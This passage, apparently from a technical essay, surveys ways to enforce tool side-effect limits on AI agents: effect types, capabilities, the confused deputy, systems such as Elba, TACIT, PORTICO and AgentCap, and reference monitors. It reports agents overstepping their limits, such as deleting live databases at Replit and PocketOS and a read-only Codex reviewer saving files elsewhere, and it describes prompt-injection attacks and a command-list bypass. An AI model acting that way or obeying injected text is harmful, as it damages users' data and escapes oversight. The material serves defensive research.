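A call to `retry` has the same effects as `f`. Without the effect variable, the developer would have to either restrict `retry` to pure functions, which seldom need retrying, or declare that it may have any effect, which would make every tool that used `retry` appear to use the network.

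Such signatures can get long, and Rytz, Odersky and Haller, in *Lightweight Polymorphic Effects*, consider this verbosity the main obstacle to everyday use. When they wrote, the only effect system in a widely used industrial language was Java's checked exceptions, which track the errors a method may raise.

### Allowing everything except a named effect

An effect variable can stand for any effects, including ones that a developer wants to rule out. *With or Without You* (Lutze, Madsen and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding intersection and complement to the usual union of effect sets. For sets of effects P and Q, P − Q is then the intersection of P with the complement of Q. This lets a function accept another function with any effects except those in a given set, a feature the paper calls effect exclusion.

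Lee and colleagues illustrate it with a scheduler that stores tasks and runs them later. A task that waits for something, such as keyboard input, would hold up all the others. The scheduler therefore accepts any task `f` without the effect `Block`:

```
f: Unit -> Unit \ ef - Block
```

If a programmer tries to schedule a task that reads a line from the keyboard, the compiler looks for a value of `ef` that still contains `Block` after `Block` has been removed. None exists, so it reports an error.

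The minus sign has a different meaning in a function's result. Lee and colleagues also describe a function that runs `f` and catches any division by zero. Its own effects are `ef - {DivByZero}`, so if `f` may print and divide by zero, the whole call may only print. Here the minus sign guarantees to the caller that the effect is absent, whereas on a parameter it restricts which tasks can be supplied.

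Lutze and colleagues proved that "no excluded effect is ever performed". The later proof by Lee and colleagues shows why this holds. Their model of a running program marks any code from which an effect is excluded. A program that attempts the effect inside the marked code has no permitted next step and gets stuck. They then prove that a program that passes the type check either has finished or can take another step, and that each step leaves a program that would still pass. So a checked program never gets stuck, and therefore never attempts an excluded effect.

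Lee and colleagues verified their proofs with Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Nobody had done this for the 2023 system. But the proofs are about a small model language. The paper only sketches the translation from Flix's core to that model, and a bug in the Flix compiler could still let an excluded effect through.

To find out whether programmers need to exclude effects, Lutze and colleagues searched open-source projects and found 59 code fragments that depend on such exclusion to work correctly. Each had a comment indicating that some effect must not occur, according to the description of the accompanying code from ICFP (2023), the conference that published the work. The researchers rewrote all 59 in Flix so that the compiler enforces this restriction.

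Madsen's *Effectful Programming in the Flix Programming Language* gives two signatures that each forbid one effect. The first is for an exception handler, which may do anything except throw another exception. The second is for code that responds to a mouse click, which may do anything except block, because the window would freeze while it waited.

In the 59 fragments, programmers wrote prohibitions in plain-language comments, which their compilers ignore, much as tool developers write them in tool descriptions. The researchers selected code that already had such comments, so the fragments don't show how often programmers need exclusion.

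A host could use the same mechanism to accept any plug-in without the `Net` effect. But `ef - Net` excludes only `Net`, so it would also allow any effect added to the language later. For a tool from a stranger, a bound such as {FileWrite} is safer. Exclusion is more useful for a scheduler or a retry helper, whose developer can't list the effects of all the code it has to accept.

### Checking code that an agent writes

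Some agents write short programs that call several tools and process the results, instead of requesting one call at a time. A host can type-check such a program before running it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents Elba, a system that does this in Haskell, whose types record effects.

The application's developer calls a function named `agent` with a prompt, a list of available functions and the required result type. Elba has the model write a Haskell program and checks it against that type. Elba runs the program only if it passes the check, and otherwise returns the error to the model, which tries again.

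In their simplest example, the agent is a calculator and the required type is `Int`, a whole number. Suppose a user asks it to delete every file on the server and then compute a factorial, and the model writes a program that does both. Deleting files has the type `IO`, and in Haskell one `IO` step gives the whole program an `IO` type. That doesn't match `Int`, so the program never runs. The model can fall for the request completely without any file being at risk. (Haskell has a few functions that evade this rule, but Elba can restrict the model to Safe Haskell, a version of the language without them.)

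Most agents need some effects, so a developer can define a type that permits only chosen ones. The researchers' bibliography agent may use only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. Its type, `BibIO`, allows three operations: searching DBLP, fetching an entry and appending an entry to a file. Haskell's general `writeFile` function belongs to `IO`, so a program that uses it fails the check. The append operation accepts only entries that the fetch operation returned, so the model cannot add an invented one.

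The program can call `agent` again after reading a search result, and the new agent's program must have the same type or a stricter one. This is an advantage over matching the text of commands against a list. Zhou and colleagues cite a March 2026 fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which checked only the first of several joined shell commands against its list of forbidden ones.

The researchers tested Elba on the Slack tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. All four models resisted all 105 attacks even without a policy, so the team simulated a much worse case. They altered Elba so that any sub-agent that read the planted text received it as its task. The table shows the results of 735 runs for each model and setting.

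| Model | Attacks resisted, no policy | Attacks resisted, policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

With the policy on, no attack succeeded, but the agents completed between 33% and 44% fewer tasks, because the policy also blocked legitimate actions.

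The perfect score depended on both type checking and a run-time guard. The policy used LIO, an existing Haskell library that labels data by its source and raises an error at run time when a program that has read untrusted data tries to write somewhere that requires more trust. The type check made sure that the model's programs could reach Slack only through LIO. The experiment is therefore good evidence for combining the two methods. In the calculator case, the type check alone is enough.

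### Effects that a simulation hides

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in *ETAS* and designed a new language for whole agent systems. In one of the incidents that motivated it, a Codex sub-agent that was supposed to do a read-only review of code changes generated an unrelated image and saved it outside the project. Checking only the project's files would have found nothing wrong, because they were unchanged.

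In ETAS, each tool and agent has a declared set of effects that may reach its caller. A developer can add rules, called specs, about what the code may request and in what order. These lines come from the paper's example, in which one agent proposes a change to some code and a person approves it:

```
tool read_source(path: string) → string ![Repo.read]
spec ReviewOnly = +Agentic.infer & +Repo.read
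spec ApprovedApply = Approval.request >> Repo.apply
```

The tool may read the project. `ReviewOnly` allows the reviewing agent only to query a model and read the project. `ApprovedApply` requires an approval request before any write request.

Developers often want to preview a change without making it. In ETAS, code called a handler can intercept the write request and return without writing. Other effect systems would drop the write from the declared effects because the handler stops it. But a reviewer that tries to write during a preview will succeed once somebody removes the handler. ETAS therefore keeps a separate summary of every request, including those a handler intercepts, and checks the specs against that summary.

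The compiler proves that code satisfies `ApprovedApply` if the code always requests approval before it requests a write, and rejects code that always requests the write first. If the order differs between branches, the compiler accepts the program but adds a monitor that stops any write requested before approval at run time.

`ApprovedApply` is weaker than its name suggests. A single request for approval satisfies it for any number of later writes, even if the person refuses. In the example, an ordinary `if` statement tests the answer, and the host must check that the consent covers the particular change.

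Tan and colleagues report that the compiler and run-time checks gave the expected result in all their test programs and coding-agent scenarios. They wrote all of these in ETAS, so the tests show that the implementation matches the design, but not how many existing agents the checks could handle. Their other measurements mostly concern efficiency. The compiler's optimisations cut running time by 23.2% across 26 workflows and input tokens by 67.8% across 12.

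In another experiment, an automated process revised an agent's code over five rounds and raised the agent's accuracy from 69.9% to 78.9%, while the compiler rechecked each revision against specs that the process couldn't edit. Developers could update tools the same way, keeping the prohibitions fixed while the code changes. A related system, TACIT, checks agent-written code by tracking capabilities in Scala's types.

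### Checking code inside someone else's tool

Checking the agent's program does not verify the tools it calls. Suppose Elba offered the agent a `write_file` function whose type allows only writes inside the project. The function's author would have built it from ordinary `IO` operations hidden behind that type, and those operations could include the metrics call. The agent's program would then pass the check and still send the message.

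Checking agent-written code can therefore prevent misuse, such as the deletion at Replit, if the developer leaves deletion out of the permitted operations. It does not detect misdescribed tools, because that requires checking the tool's own source.

The host would need source code in a language with an effect system. It would also have to run the checker itself and build the tool from the source it had checked, because a dishonest developer could publish one program and distribute another. Few MCP servers are likely to qualify, because many are written in Python or JavaScript, whose types don't record effects.

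Even a language with an effect system usually lets programmers override it. In Flix, this program prints a message but counts as pure:

```
def main(): Unit =
    unchecked_cast(println("Hello World") as _ \ {})
```

Flix's *Unchecked Type and Effect Casts* tells programmers never to cast an effectful expression to a pure one. The advice is enough for honest programmers, but a malicious one could use such a cast to hide a network call. A host that accepts tools from strangers would have to reject any code that contains these casts, just as Safe Haskell excludes functions that bypass Haskell's type system.

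Calls to code in other languages create a similar gap. If `write_file` uses a compression library written in C, an effect checker for Flix can't analyze the library's code. The checker can assume that the library may have any effect, but then the tool fails almost any useful bound. It can instead accept a label that the developer wrote for the library, but that again means trusting the developer.

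Every proof of this kind also depends on the labels of the most basic operations. Somebody has to label the operation that opens a connection as `Net`, and the compiler only passes that label on to the functions that call it. A label can be wrong or too narrow. If the basic operation for writing a file is labelled `FileWrite` and the path leads to a network drive, the text travels over the network while the tool still passes as making no connections. Still, there is much less to trust than with thousands of separate tool descriptions, because a language has far fewer basic operations than there are tools, and experts can review their labels once for everybody.

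None of this helps with a tool that runs on somebody else's computer. The developer could publish source code that passes every check, but the host receives only descriptions and results, and can't tell from those whether the server is running that code. If a tool is installed on the user's own machine and the proof fails, the host can still run it in a sandbox that blocks whatever the checker couldn't rule out.

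## Withholding the power to cause an effect

A program that has no way to refer to a file can't change it. A host can therefore rule out a side effect by giving a tool references only to the resources it needs, without proving anything about the tool's code. In 1966, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described an operating system that worked this way.

A capability is a reference that both names a resource and gives its holder the power to use it, and no program can make one up. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines it as an "unforgeable ticket". A path such as `tests/test_login.py` isn't a capability because anyone can type it. The operating system decides separately whether to open the file, usually by checking which user the program is running for.

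Saltzer and Schroeder's principles for designing secure systems include least privilege, under which every program works with the smallest set of powers its job requires. Their principle of fail-safe defaults, which is the reason to prefer a bound to a forbidden list, also applies to powers, so a program gets only those that somebody has granted. If an administrator forgets to grant a power the program needs, the program stops working and somebody soon notices.

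Ordinary computers follow neither principle when they run an application. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) gives the example of Solitaire, which needs only a window, the user's clicks and perhaps one file for a saved game, but runs with all of the user's powers. It could therefore search the user's email and sell the contents without breaking any rule of the operating system. Many locally installed MCP servers also run with all of the user's powers.

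### The confused deputy

Excess power can do damage even when a program is honest and its description is accurate. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called `SYSX`. Customers could run it and name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The company added code that recorded which language features people used, in a file called `STAT` in the same directory. To make this work, it gave the compiler a licence to write any file in `SYSX`.
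3. The directory also held `BILL`, the file of billing records.
4. A customer gave `(SYSX)BILL` as the name of the debugging file.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file. The system saw that the compiler had a licence for the directory and agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler wrote debugging output to the file the customer named, as intended. The customer had no power to write to `BILL`, but the compiler did. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with powers from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to specify which it was using.

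Hardy considers several checks that the compiler might have made, and each of them fails:

| Prohibition | Problem |
|---|---|
| Never write to another directory | Customers have good reasons to send output elsewhere |
| Never write debugging output to `SYSX` | Some users have legitimate access to that directory, which didn't have that name when the code was written |
| Never write to `BILL` | `SYSX` holds other sensitive files, and somebody would have to extend the rule for each new one |

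These rules depend on the file's name, but the name doesn't determine whether the write is acceptable. Writing to a file in `SYSX` is acceptable only for a user who has access to it. The right prohibition would be "never use Tymshare's licence for a customer's output", but the compiler had no way to express that to the operating system. Tymshare added a system call for switching between its licence and the user's own access, then found that some programs needed more than two such powers. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

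In a capability system, Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for `STAT`, and the customer would give it one for the debugging file. The compiler would use the first to write its statistics and the second to write its debugging output. A customer without access to `BILL` could not pass the compiler a capability for that file, so nobody would need to list the sensitive files.

Agents are open to the same trick. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) calls them "confused deputies by construction". An attacker's email can name a recipient, and the agent can then use its own mailbox access to send a message to that recipient.

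### Narrowing, revoking and passing on a capability

Unix already has something close to capabilities. Miller and Shapiro compare two commands that copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

`cp` receives two file names and opens the files itself, so it needs the power to open any file the user might name. With `cat`, the user's command shell opens both files and passes along two file descriptors, which are numbered references that only the `cat` process can use. `cat` needs only those two references, although Unix also gives it the rest of the user's powers.

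*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) lists four ways for one object to gain access to another. It can have access from the start, create the other object, receive access from its own creator, or receive access from an object that can already reach both. A tool that starts without network access can therefore get it only from something that has it and can communicate with the tool.

On its own, a capability gives complete and permanent access. To grant less, a programmer can put a small program in between, as in this simplified version of a 1974 design by David Redell:

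```
make_revocable(target):
    forwarder: pass each message on to target
    revoker:   set target to nothing
    return forwarder, revoker
```

Suppose Alice wants to lend Bob access to a folder. She gives him the forwarder and keeps the revoker. Bob can pass the forwarder on to Carol, but he can't give her more access than he has. When Alice uses the revoker, Bob and Carol both lose access. Alice can also limit them to reading by using a forwarder that ignores requests to write.

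Forwarders make it harder to see who has access. A system's list of everyone with access to the folder won't include Bob, because he has access only to the forwarder. Miller and Shapiro therefore distinguish a program's permissions, which cover what it can do directly, from its authority, which includes whatever it can cause through other programs.

### Rebuilding write_file

A capability version of `write_file` has one extra argument:

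```
write_file(project, path, content):
    file = project.open_for_writing(path)
    write content into file
```

The host supplies `project`, a capability for the project folder, and the model supplies `path` and `content` as before. The tool starts with no other powers. The capability rejects the path `../billing/settings.env` and symbolic links that lead out of the folder.

Let G be the set of effects that the tool can cause with the capabilities it holds, and let A be the set of effects it actually causes. If the tool has no other source of power, then A ⊆ G, whatever its code or arguments. The table shows which declared non-effects follow from this.

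| Declared non-effect | Follows? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no network connections | Yes | The tool has no capability for the network |
| Changes nothing outside the project | Yes | `project` reaches only that folder |
| Starts no other programs | Yes | The tool has no capability for starting them |
| Never empties an existing file | No | `project` allows overwriting |
| Never writes to the wrong project file | No | The model still picks the path |
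| Reveals nothing about the project | No | The tool's result goes to the model, which may pass it on |

A metrics call left in the code fails, as does one hidden in a library or added in an update. A developer who forgot about the call will probably discover it when the tool first runs, whereas a missing line in a description causes no error. To keep the metrics, the developer has to add a second capability to the argument list, where the host can see it. The host could then supply a capability that accepts only a tool's name and a number, or one that discards everything when the project is confidential.

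A narrower capability that can create files but not open existing ones would also prevent the tool from emptying a file. Alternatively, the host could open the file itself and pass the tool only that open file. A University of Texas lecture, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, fixes Hardy's compiler this way by having a launcher open the debugging file and pass its descriptor to the compiler. But the host should look up the model's chosen path through `project`, because opening it with all of the user's powers would make the host a confused deputy itself.

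The tool's authority is still larger than its permissions. The file it creates, `tests/test_login.py`, is a program that a test runner will later execute, often with the developer's full permissions. A malicious version of `write_file` could add code to the test that sends data over the network. The declaration "makes no network connections" would still be true of the tool, but the data would get out unless somebody also confined the test runner.

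This assumes that the tool can't get power from anywhere else. In Python, any function can import a networking library, so a `write_file` with a `project` argument could ignore that argument and use the network. Miller and Shapiro also exclude Java, because its shared static variables let objects communicate without references to each other. The host therefore needs a language designed for capabilities or a sandbox around the process. Neither helps with a tool on somebody else's server, and the same is true of proofs from source code.

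### Checking capabilities in an agent's code

Agents can also write programs in a language designed for capabilities. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, an MCP server that checks and runs Scala code from an agent. Like Elba, TACIT rejects a forbidden program before it starts. Its types record which capabilities each value can use, rather than which kinds of effect an expression may have.

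The list of capabilities is called a capture set. Here `f` is a file that the program may write to:

```
(s: String) => f.write(s)      : String ->{f} Unit
(s: String) => s.toUpperCase   : String -> String
```

The function on the first line writes text to the file, so its type has the capture set `{f}`. The other function only capitalizes letters, so its capture set is empty and the function is pure. As with effect types, the set may be larger than necessary but never too small.

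TACIT uses capture sets to protect confidential data. When an agent's program reads a file from a folder marked as classified, it receives the text in a wrapper called `Classified`. The program can apply only pure functions to the text, and the result stays in the wrapper. The capitalising function passes this check, but the one that writes to `f` fails. Odersky and colleagues call this local purity because only the code that handles the classified text has to be pure. The rest of the program can still use files and the network.

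If the program prints a classified text, the model receives `Classified(****)` and the user sees the real text in a separate output. The program can also ask a second, trusted model to summarize the text, and the summary comes back in the same wrapper. This design enforces something close to "sends nothing about the file to anyone", a restriction that MCP has no annotation for.

Capabilities in TACIT also expire. A program gets access to a folder for the length of one block of code:

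```
requestFileSystem("/data"): fs =>
    fs.access("report.txt").read()
```

The capability `fs` stops working when the block ends. If a program tries to keep it by returning a function that uses `fs` later, the compiler rejects the program because the function's type would have to mention `fs`, which has no meaning outside the block. Using a path outside `/data` causes an error at run time. Programs request network access and outside commands in the same way, with a list of permitted hosts or commands.

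The guarantee depends on the Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the system that runs the code and the trusted model. It holds even if the agent's main model is completely hostile. Agent code has to use a restricted form of Scala that forbids unchecked casts, a loophole in Flix. Library authors can exempt their own modules from the restrictions, but are then responsible for making those modules safe. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the underlying type system, but not yet for the restricted language as a whole.

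Odersky and colleagues tested whether agents leaked secrets from a software project that contained API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections and added 11 malicious requests, for 131 trials per model and mode. The table shows how often the agent's output contained no secrets.

| Model | With `Classified` | Without |
|---|---|---|
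| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% |

Without the wrapper, there were 13 leaks. Ten came from the malicious requests, where the user asked for the secrets outright or pretended to be someone in authority. Only three came from the 240 prompt-injection trials, so the wrapper had few successful injections to prevent. The results show that protection no longer depended on the model. MiniMax gave away secrets in eight of the 11 malicious requests and Sonnet in two, and neither did with the wrapper. The researchers designed this test around the property their types enforce. On the standard tasks of AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, TACIT blocked every injection except one.

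Writing Scala had little effect on how well the models did ordinary tasks. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with normal tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software problems from GitHub, MiniMax scored 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without. The models had to correct and resubmit at most 7.9% of their τ²-bench programs.

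Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that TACIT doesn't control what an outside command does once it has started. They suggest permitting only specific safe commands, such as `git diff` and the build tool `sbt`, and adding a sandbox where security is critical. `sbt` seems a risky example, because its build files contain Scala code, and an agent that can edit them can make `sbt` run almost anything. Side channels are another gap. A pure function can't send a secret anywhere, but it could take longer to finish if the secret starts with a certain letter, which would reveal that letter to anyone timing it.

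### Fitting the grant to the task

TACIT enforces a grant, but somebody still has to decide what to grant. One approach is to grant few permissions at first and let the agent request more. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, which does this for coding agents. A written contract for each task lists the initial permissions, the extra ones the agent may request, and the event that ends each extra one.

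In one example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`. It starts with access to the API file and its tests. When it requests the serialization file, PORTICO finds a matching rule in the contract and issues a temporary handle. Once the tests pass, the handle stops working. A request to read the project's packaging notes fails because the contract doesn't make them available.

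Santos-Grueiro tested this on 37 coding tasks, with five runs of each:

| Access | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Broad access throughout | 97% |
| Initial permissions only | 21% |
| Initial permissions, more on request | 87% |

To test expiry, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same handles at the same times but never withdrew them. In ten runs, the agent tried to reuse a handle after its purpose had ended. PORTICO refused all ten attempts, and the other version allowed all ten. PORTICO also recorded no forbidden effects in the 37 tasks, but the same contract determined both what PORTICO blocked and what counted as forbidden, which weakens this evidence.

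Expiry can interrupt legitimate work. In an additional test on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 runs with expiring permissions and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some contracts withdrew a permission too early, and some agents didn't ask for it again.

Deciding how much power to grant includes deciding who may fill in the details. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result in a named GitHub repository. Hidden text in one PDF tells the agent to use the attacker's repository instead. This is the confused deputy again, since the agent would be using its own power to post to a repository named by the PDF. A rule that permits posting to GitHub wouldn't stop this attack.

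The IntentCap system builds each grant from the user's request, the workflow instructions, the tool's schema and data found during the task. Each source may fill in only certain fields. For example, PDFs can supply a table's contents, but only the user can supply the repository. A language model proposes the grant, and an ordinary program checks that every field came from the right source and that the grant doesn't exceed what the user authorised. The grant expires after one use.

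IntentCap accepted no unsafe action among 3,746 security-sensitive events replayed from existing benchmarks. When the researchers treated all four sources as equally trustworthy, the checker accepted 94% of the events it should have refused, so it matters a great deal who supplied a value. But replaying recorded events doesn't show how a live agent would respond to a refusal, and the researchers haven't yet measured how often complete attacks succeed or how much delay the checks add.

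Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) tested live agents in *AGENTCAP*. AgentCap gives an agent a short-lived signed token for each approved call. The token names the action, the resource and the stated purpose. Like IntentCap, AgentCap checks where sensitive arguments came from, so it can refuse a payment whose recipient appears only in an untrusted document.

An agent can pass a token on to a helper, but only in a weaker form. The new token covers the same action and resource. If b is the number of calls allowed, e the expiry time and d the number of times the token can still be passed on, the new token must have b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d. Because d falls each time, the chain has to end.

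The table shows the effect on two prompt-injection benchmarks. The last two columns give the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completed while under attack.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks succeeding, without | Attacks succeeding, with | Tasks completed, without | Tasks completed, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
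| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 69.9% |

When there was no attack, AgentCap lowered task success by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. Some of the attacks that still succeeded were meant only to make the agent say something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others succeeded because the policy hadn't marked an argument as sensitive or a source as untrusted. The researchers haven't tested AgentCap against attackers who study the policy and look for such gaps.

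### Broad tools and unpredictable tasks

Useful agents often need a shell, and nobody can list in advance every file and command that a bug fix will involve. PORTICO's results support this objection, since agents limited to their initial permissions completed only 21% of the tasks. Having a model guess the limits can also block legitimate work. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent, which uses a model to write policies for each task. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap, but agents using Progent completed 59.6% of their tasks under attack, compared with 74.9% for those using AgentCap. Progent's policies often permitted only the argument values that the model had foreseen.

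Letting agents request more permissions raised PORTICO's completion rate to 87%, which answers much of the objection. But someone who knew the task had already written every extra permission into the contract. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao similarly wrote AgentCap's policies after reading the benchmark's task descriptions, though before running the tests. Neither experiment shows how well anyone can write a grant for a task they haven't seen, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long the contracts took to write.

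The shell is harder to restrict. PORTICO works out which files and network addresses a command would use, and if it can't classify the command, it denies it or asks for approval. Its test covered only commands that agents had issued, not everything a shell can do. A command such as `python script.py` reveals little about its effects, because those depend on the script. For such tools, limiting the process that runs the command makes more sense than interpreting the command.

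The objection is weaker when only a few dangerous powers are withheld. It was easy to predict that the agents at Replit and PocketOS would not need to delete a live database, even though nobody could have predicted every file they would need. Iyer and Suresh Babu propose hiding such high-risk tools until a trusted step, such as the user confirming a recipient, has authorised their use. An agent summarising an email then has no tool for sending one. The protection fails if text from the email can forge the confirmation, and it doesn't prevent misuse once the tool is available.

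A host can limit the effects a shell can cause by starting it without database credentials or a route to the company's live servers. The agent can still run any command on the project's files. If the task turns out to need the database, commands that use it will fail, and the agent will have to ask for access.

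## Blocking forbidden effects while a tool runs

A shell started without database credentials can't delete the database, but it can still use its remaining powers in ways the user has forbidden. To stop those uses, the host needs a component that checks each action when a program attempts it. Computer scientists call this a reference monitor and usually credit the idea to Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. Programs must be unable to bypass or alter the monitor, and its code must be small enough for experts to check thoroughly.

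### Four places to put a monitor

A tool-call gateway sits between the host and the server. For a call to `write_file`, it receives the tool's name, the path and the full text, and the host can also give it the user's request. It can reject a path outside the project or search the text for an API key. But after it forwards the call, it gets no information until the result comes back, so it can't detect the metrics message.

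The operating system handles every request a program makes to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. A sandbox at this level can block the metrics message no matter which library sends it, and it checks the file a symbolic link points to. But one server process often runs many tools, so the sandbox usually can't tell which tool call led to a request.

A network firewall can block the metrics message based on its destination. It can also measure how much data goes to each destination, though encryption usually hides the contents. It can't block changes to local files because they don't pass through the network.

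The service that holds the data can apply rules to every program that uses it. At PocketOS, for example, the agent's raw web request still had to go through Railway's API, where Railway later added the 48-hour delay. `write_file` normally changes local files, so the last column below assumes that the project is on a company file server.

| Declared non-effect | Gateway | Operating system | Network | File server |
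|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no network connections | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Writes nothing outside the project | Partly, as it may miss a symbolic link | Yes | No | Yes, for files it holds |
| Never empties an existing file | Only if it can look up the path | Yes | No | Yes |
| Starts no other programs | No | Yes | No | No |
| Never saves an API key in the file | Yes, for keys it recognises | Rarely | No | Yes, for keys it recognises |

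The operating system can enforce most prohibitions on side effects when a tool runs on the user's own machine. When the tool runs on somebody else's computer, the user's operating system and network handle only the request to that computer, so the user has to rely on the gateway and the service the tool acts on to enforce the prohibitions.

Whether one program makes all the checks seems to matter less. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, Liu (2026) compared a central runtime with a gateway and a service that split the same eight rules between them. Under one rule, a user's approval can't authorise a call unless a matching grant already exists. Both designs stopped all 18 scripted attacks and completed all 25 legitimate tasks. A weaker setup, with scanners that only gave warnings and an operator who accepted every approval prompt, let 11 attacks through. Declining every prompt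 reduced this to three but blocked 11 legitimate tasks. Liu designed the attacks around the eight rules, so the perfect scores are better evidence about where to put the checks than about how many real attacks would fail.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that some declarations cannot be enforced by any monitor that works by watching a program and stopping it. Such a monitor has information only about the steps the program has taken so far, not about what it will do next or what it would have done with different data.

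Let σ be a run of the program, meaning a sequence of steps, and let P(σ) mean that the policy accepts the run. A monitor can enforce the policy only if three conditions hold:

1. The policy judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
2. Nothing that happens later can repair a violation. If P(τ) is false for a partial run τ, it is false for every continuation of τ.
3. Every violation shows after a finite number of steps. If P(σ) is false, then P is already false for the first i steps of σ, for some i.

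Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. "Makes no network connections" is one, because the step that opens a connection definitely violates it. A bound or a list of forbidden effects also qualifies if the monitor can observe each effect as a step.

The requirement that a tool restore any setting it changes fails the second condition. If a tool opens a firewall, the monitor can't treat this as a violation, because the tool may close the firewall again. If the tool crashes before doing so, the monitor can no longer block the change. A monitor can enforce Dafny's ban on temporary changes, but not ACSL's looser rule, which allows them. A system such as Atomix has more options because it can hold back or reverse effects.

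A promise to reply within ten seconds meets all three of Schneider's conditions but can't be enforced by stopping the tool, because the deadline would still pass without a reply. The conditions are therefore necessary but not always sufficient.

To enforce a safety property, a monitor can use an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. The one below enforces "no network send after reading a secret file", and is adapted from an example of Schneider's:

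```
state CLEAN (start)
    reads a secret file   ->  SECRET
    any other step        ->  CLEAN
state SECRET
    sends to the network  ->  no rule, so stop the program
    any other step        ->  SECRET
```

Suppose one server provides `write_file` and a tool for reading files. The first call to `write_file` sends its metrics message and writes the file, because the server hasn't read a secret yet. The agent then reads a settings file containing an API key, which moves the automaton to SECRET. On the next call to `write_file`, the monitor stops the server when it tries to send the metrics message. The tool sends the message before writing the file, so the user doesn't get the file either. A less strict monitor could return an error for the message and let the tool continue.

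The automaton is stricter than it needs to be. It blocks the metrics message, which contains only a tool's name and a number and may have nothing to do with the key. To determine whether the message depends on the key, a monitor would need to know what the tool would have sent if the key had been different. Observing a single run can't show this, so the practical solution is to block every message.

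Schneider also points out that such a rule covers only the ways of sending that somebody has identified. If `write_file` saves the key in a folder that another program copies to the cloud, the automaton stays in SECRET and allows the write. Adding monitors can help, because an effect then has to satisfy all of them.

### Declarations that a platform enforces

Programming platforms differ widely in how they treat a promise that a function changes nothing. On Ethereum, a network where programs called contracts often run code written by strangers, developers make this promise by marking a function as `view`. According to Secureum's *State Modification*, the compiler for Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, has used the `STATICCALL` instruction to call these functions since version 0.5.0. The Ethereum Foundation's *EIP-214 STATICCALL* explains that any attempt to change the contract's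 data or send money during such a call makes it fail. Aztec, a network built on Ethereum, checks its own `view` label at run time rather than when compiling a contract. A function with the label fails if it makes a change or calls another contract that makes one.

Databases offer something similar in read-only transactions. PostgreSQL and MySQL both reject the second line here:

```
START TRANSACTION READ ONLY;
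DELETE FROM customers;
```

Read-only transactions still allow changes to temporary tables, which only the current session can use. The restriction ends with the transaction, so a model could send `COMMIT` to end it and then delete data. A tool that passes a model's SQL commands straight to the database must prevent this.

MySQL also has labels for stored functions and procedures, which are programs kept in the database. The label `READS SQL DATA` indicates that a program reads data but doesn't write any. MySQL's *CREATE PROCEDURE and CREATE FUNCTION Statements* describes these labels as "advisory only", so the database will run a deletion inside a function labeled `READS SQL DATA`. The same function would fail inside a read-only transaction.

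MySQL's default makes the problem worse, because a program with no label is treated as neither reading nor writing data. The manual's example procedure, which counts the cities in a country, has no label but reads a table, so its default label is false. MCP's defaults, by contrast, treat an unlabeled tool as one that may make destructive changes.

MySQL does act on another declaration, `DETERMINISTIC`, without checking it. The label means that a function always returns the same result for the same input, and the manual says MySQL relies on the creator's "honesty". If the label is false, MySQL may plan a query wrongly and return unexpected results.

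| Declaration | If the code tries to make a change |
|---|---|
| `view` on Ethereum | The call fails |
| Read-only transaction | The database rejects the change |
| `READS SQL DATA` in MySQL | The change goes ahead |
| `readOnlyHint: true` in MCP | The change goes ahead unless something else stops it |

Ethereum can enforce its label because every change to its data goes through a few known instructions. An ordinary computer has many more ways to cause effects, but a host could still enforce much of `readOnlyHint` by giving the tool a read-only view of the disk and a read-only database connection. A developer who applied the hint wrongly would then get an error message, and the user's data would be safe.

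### A manifest and a sandbox for each server

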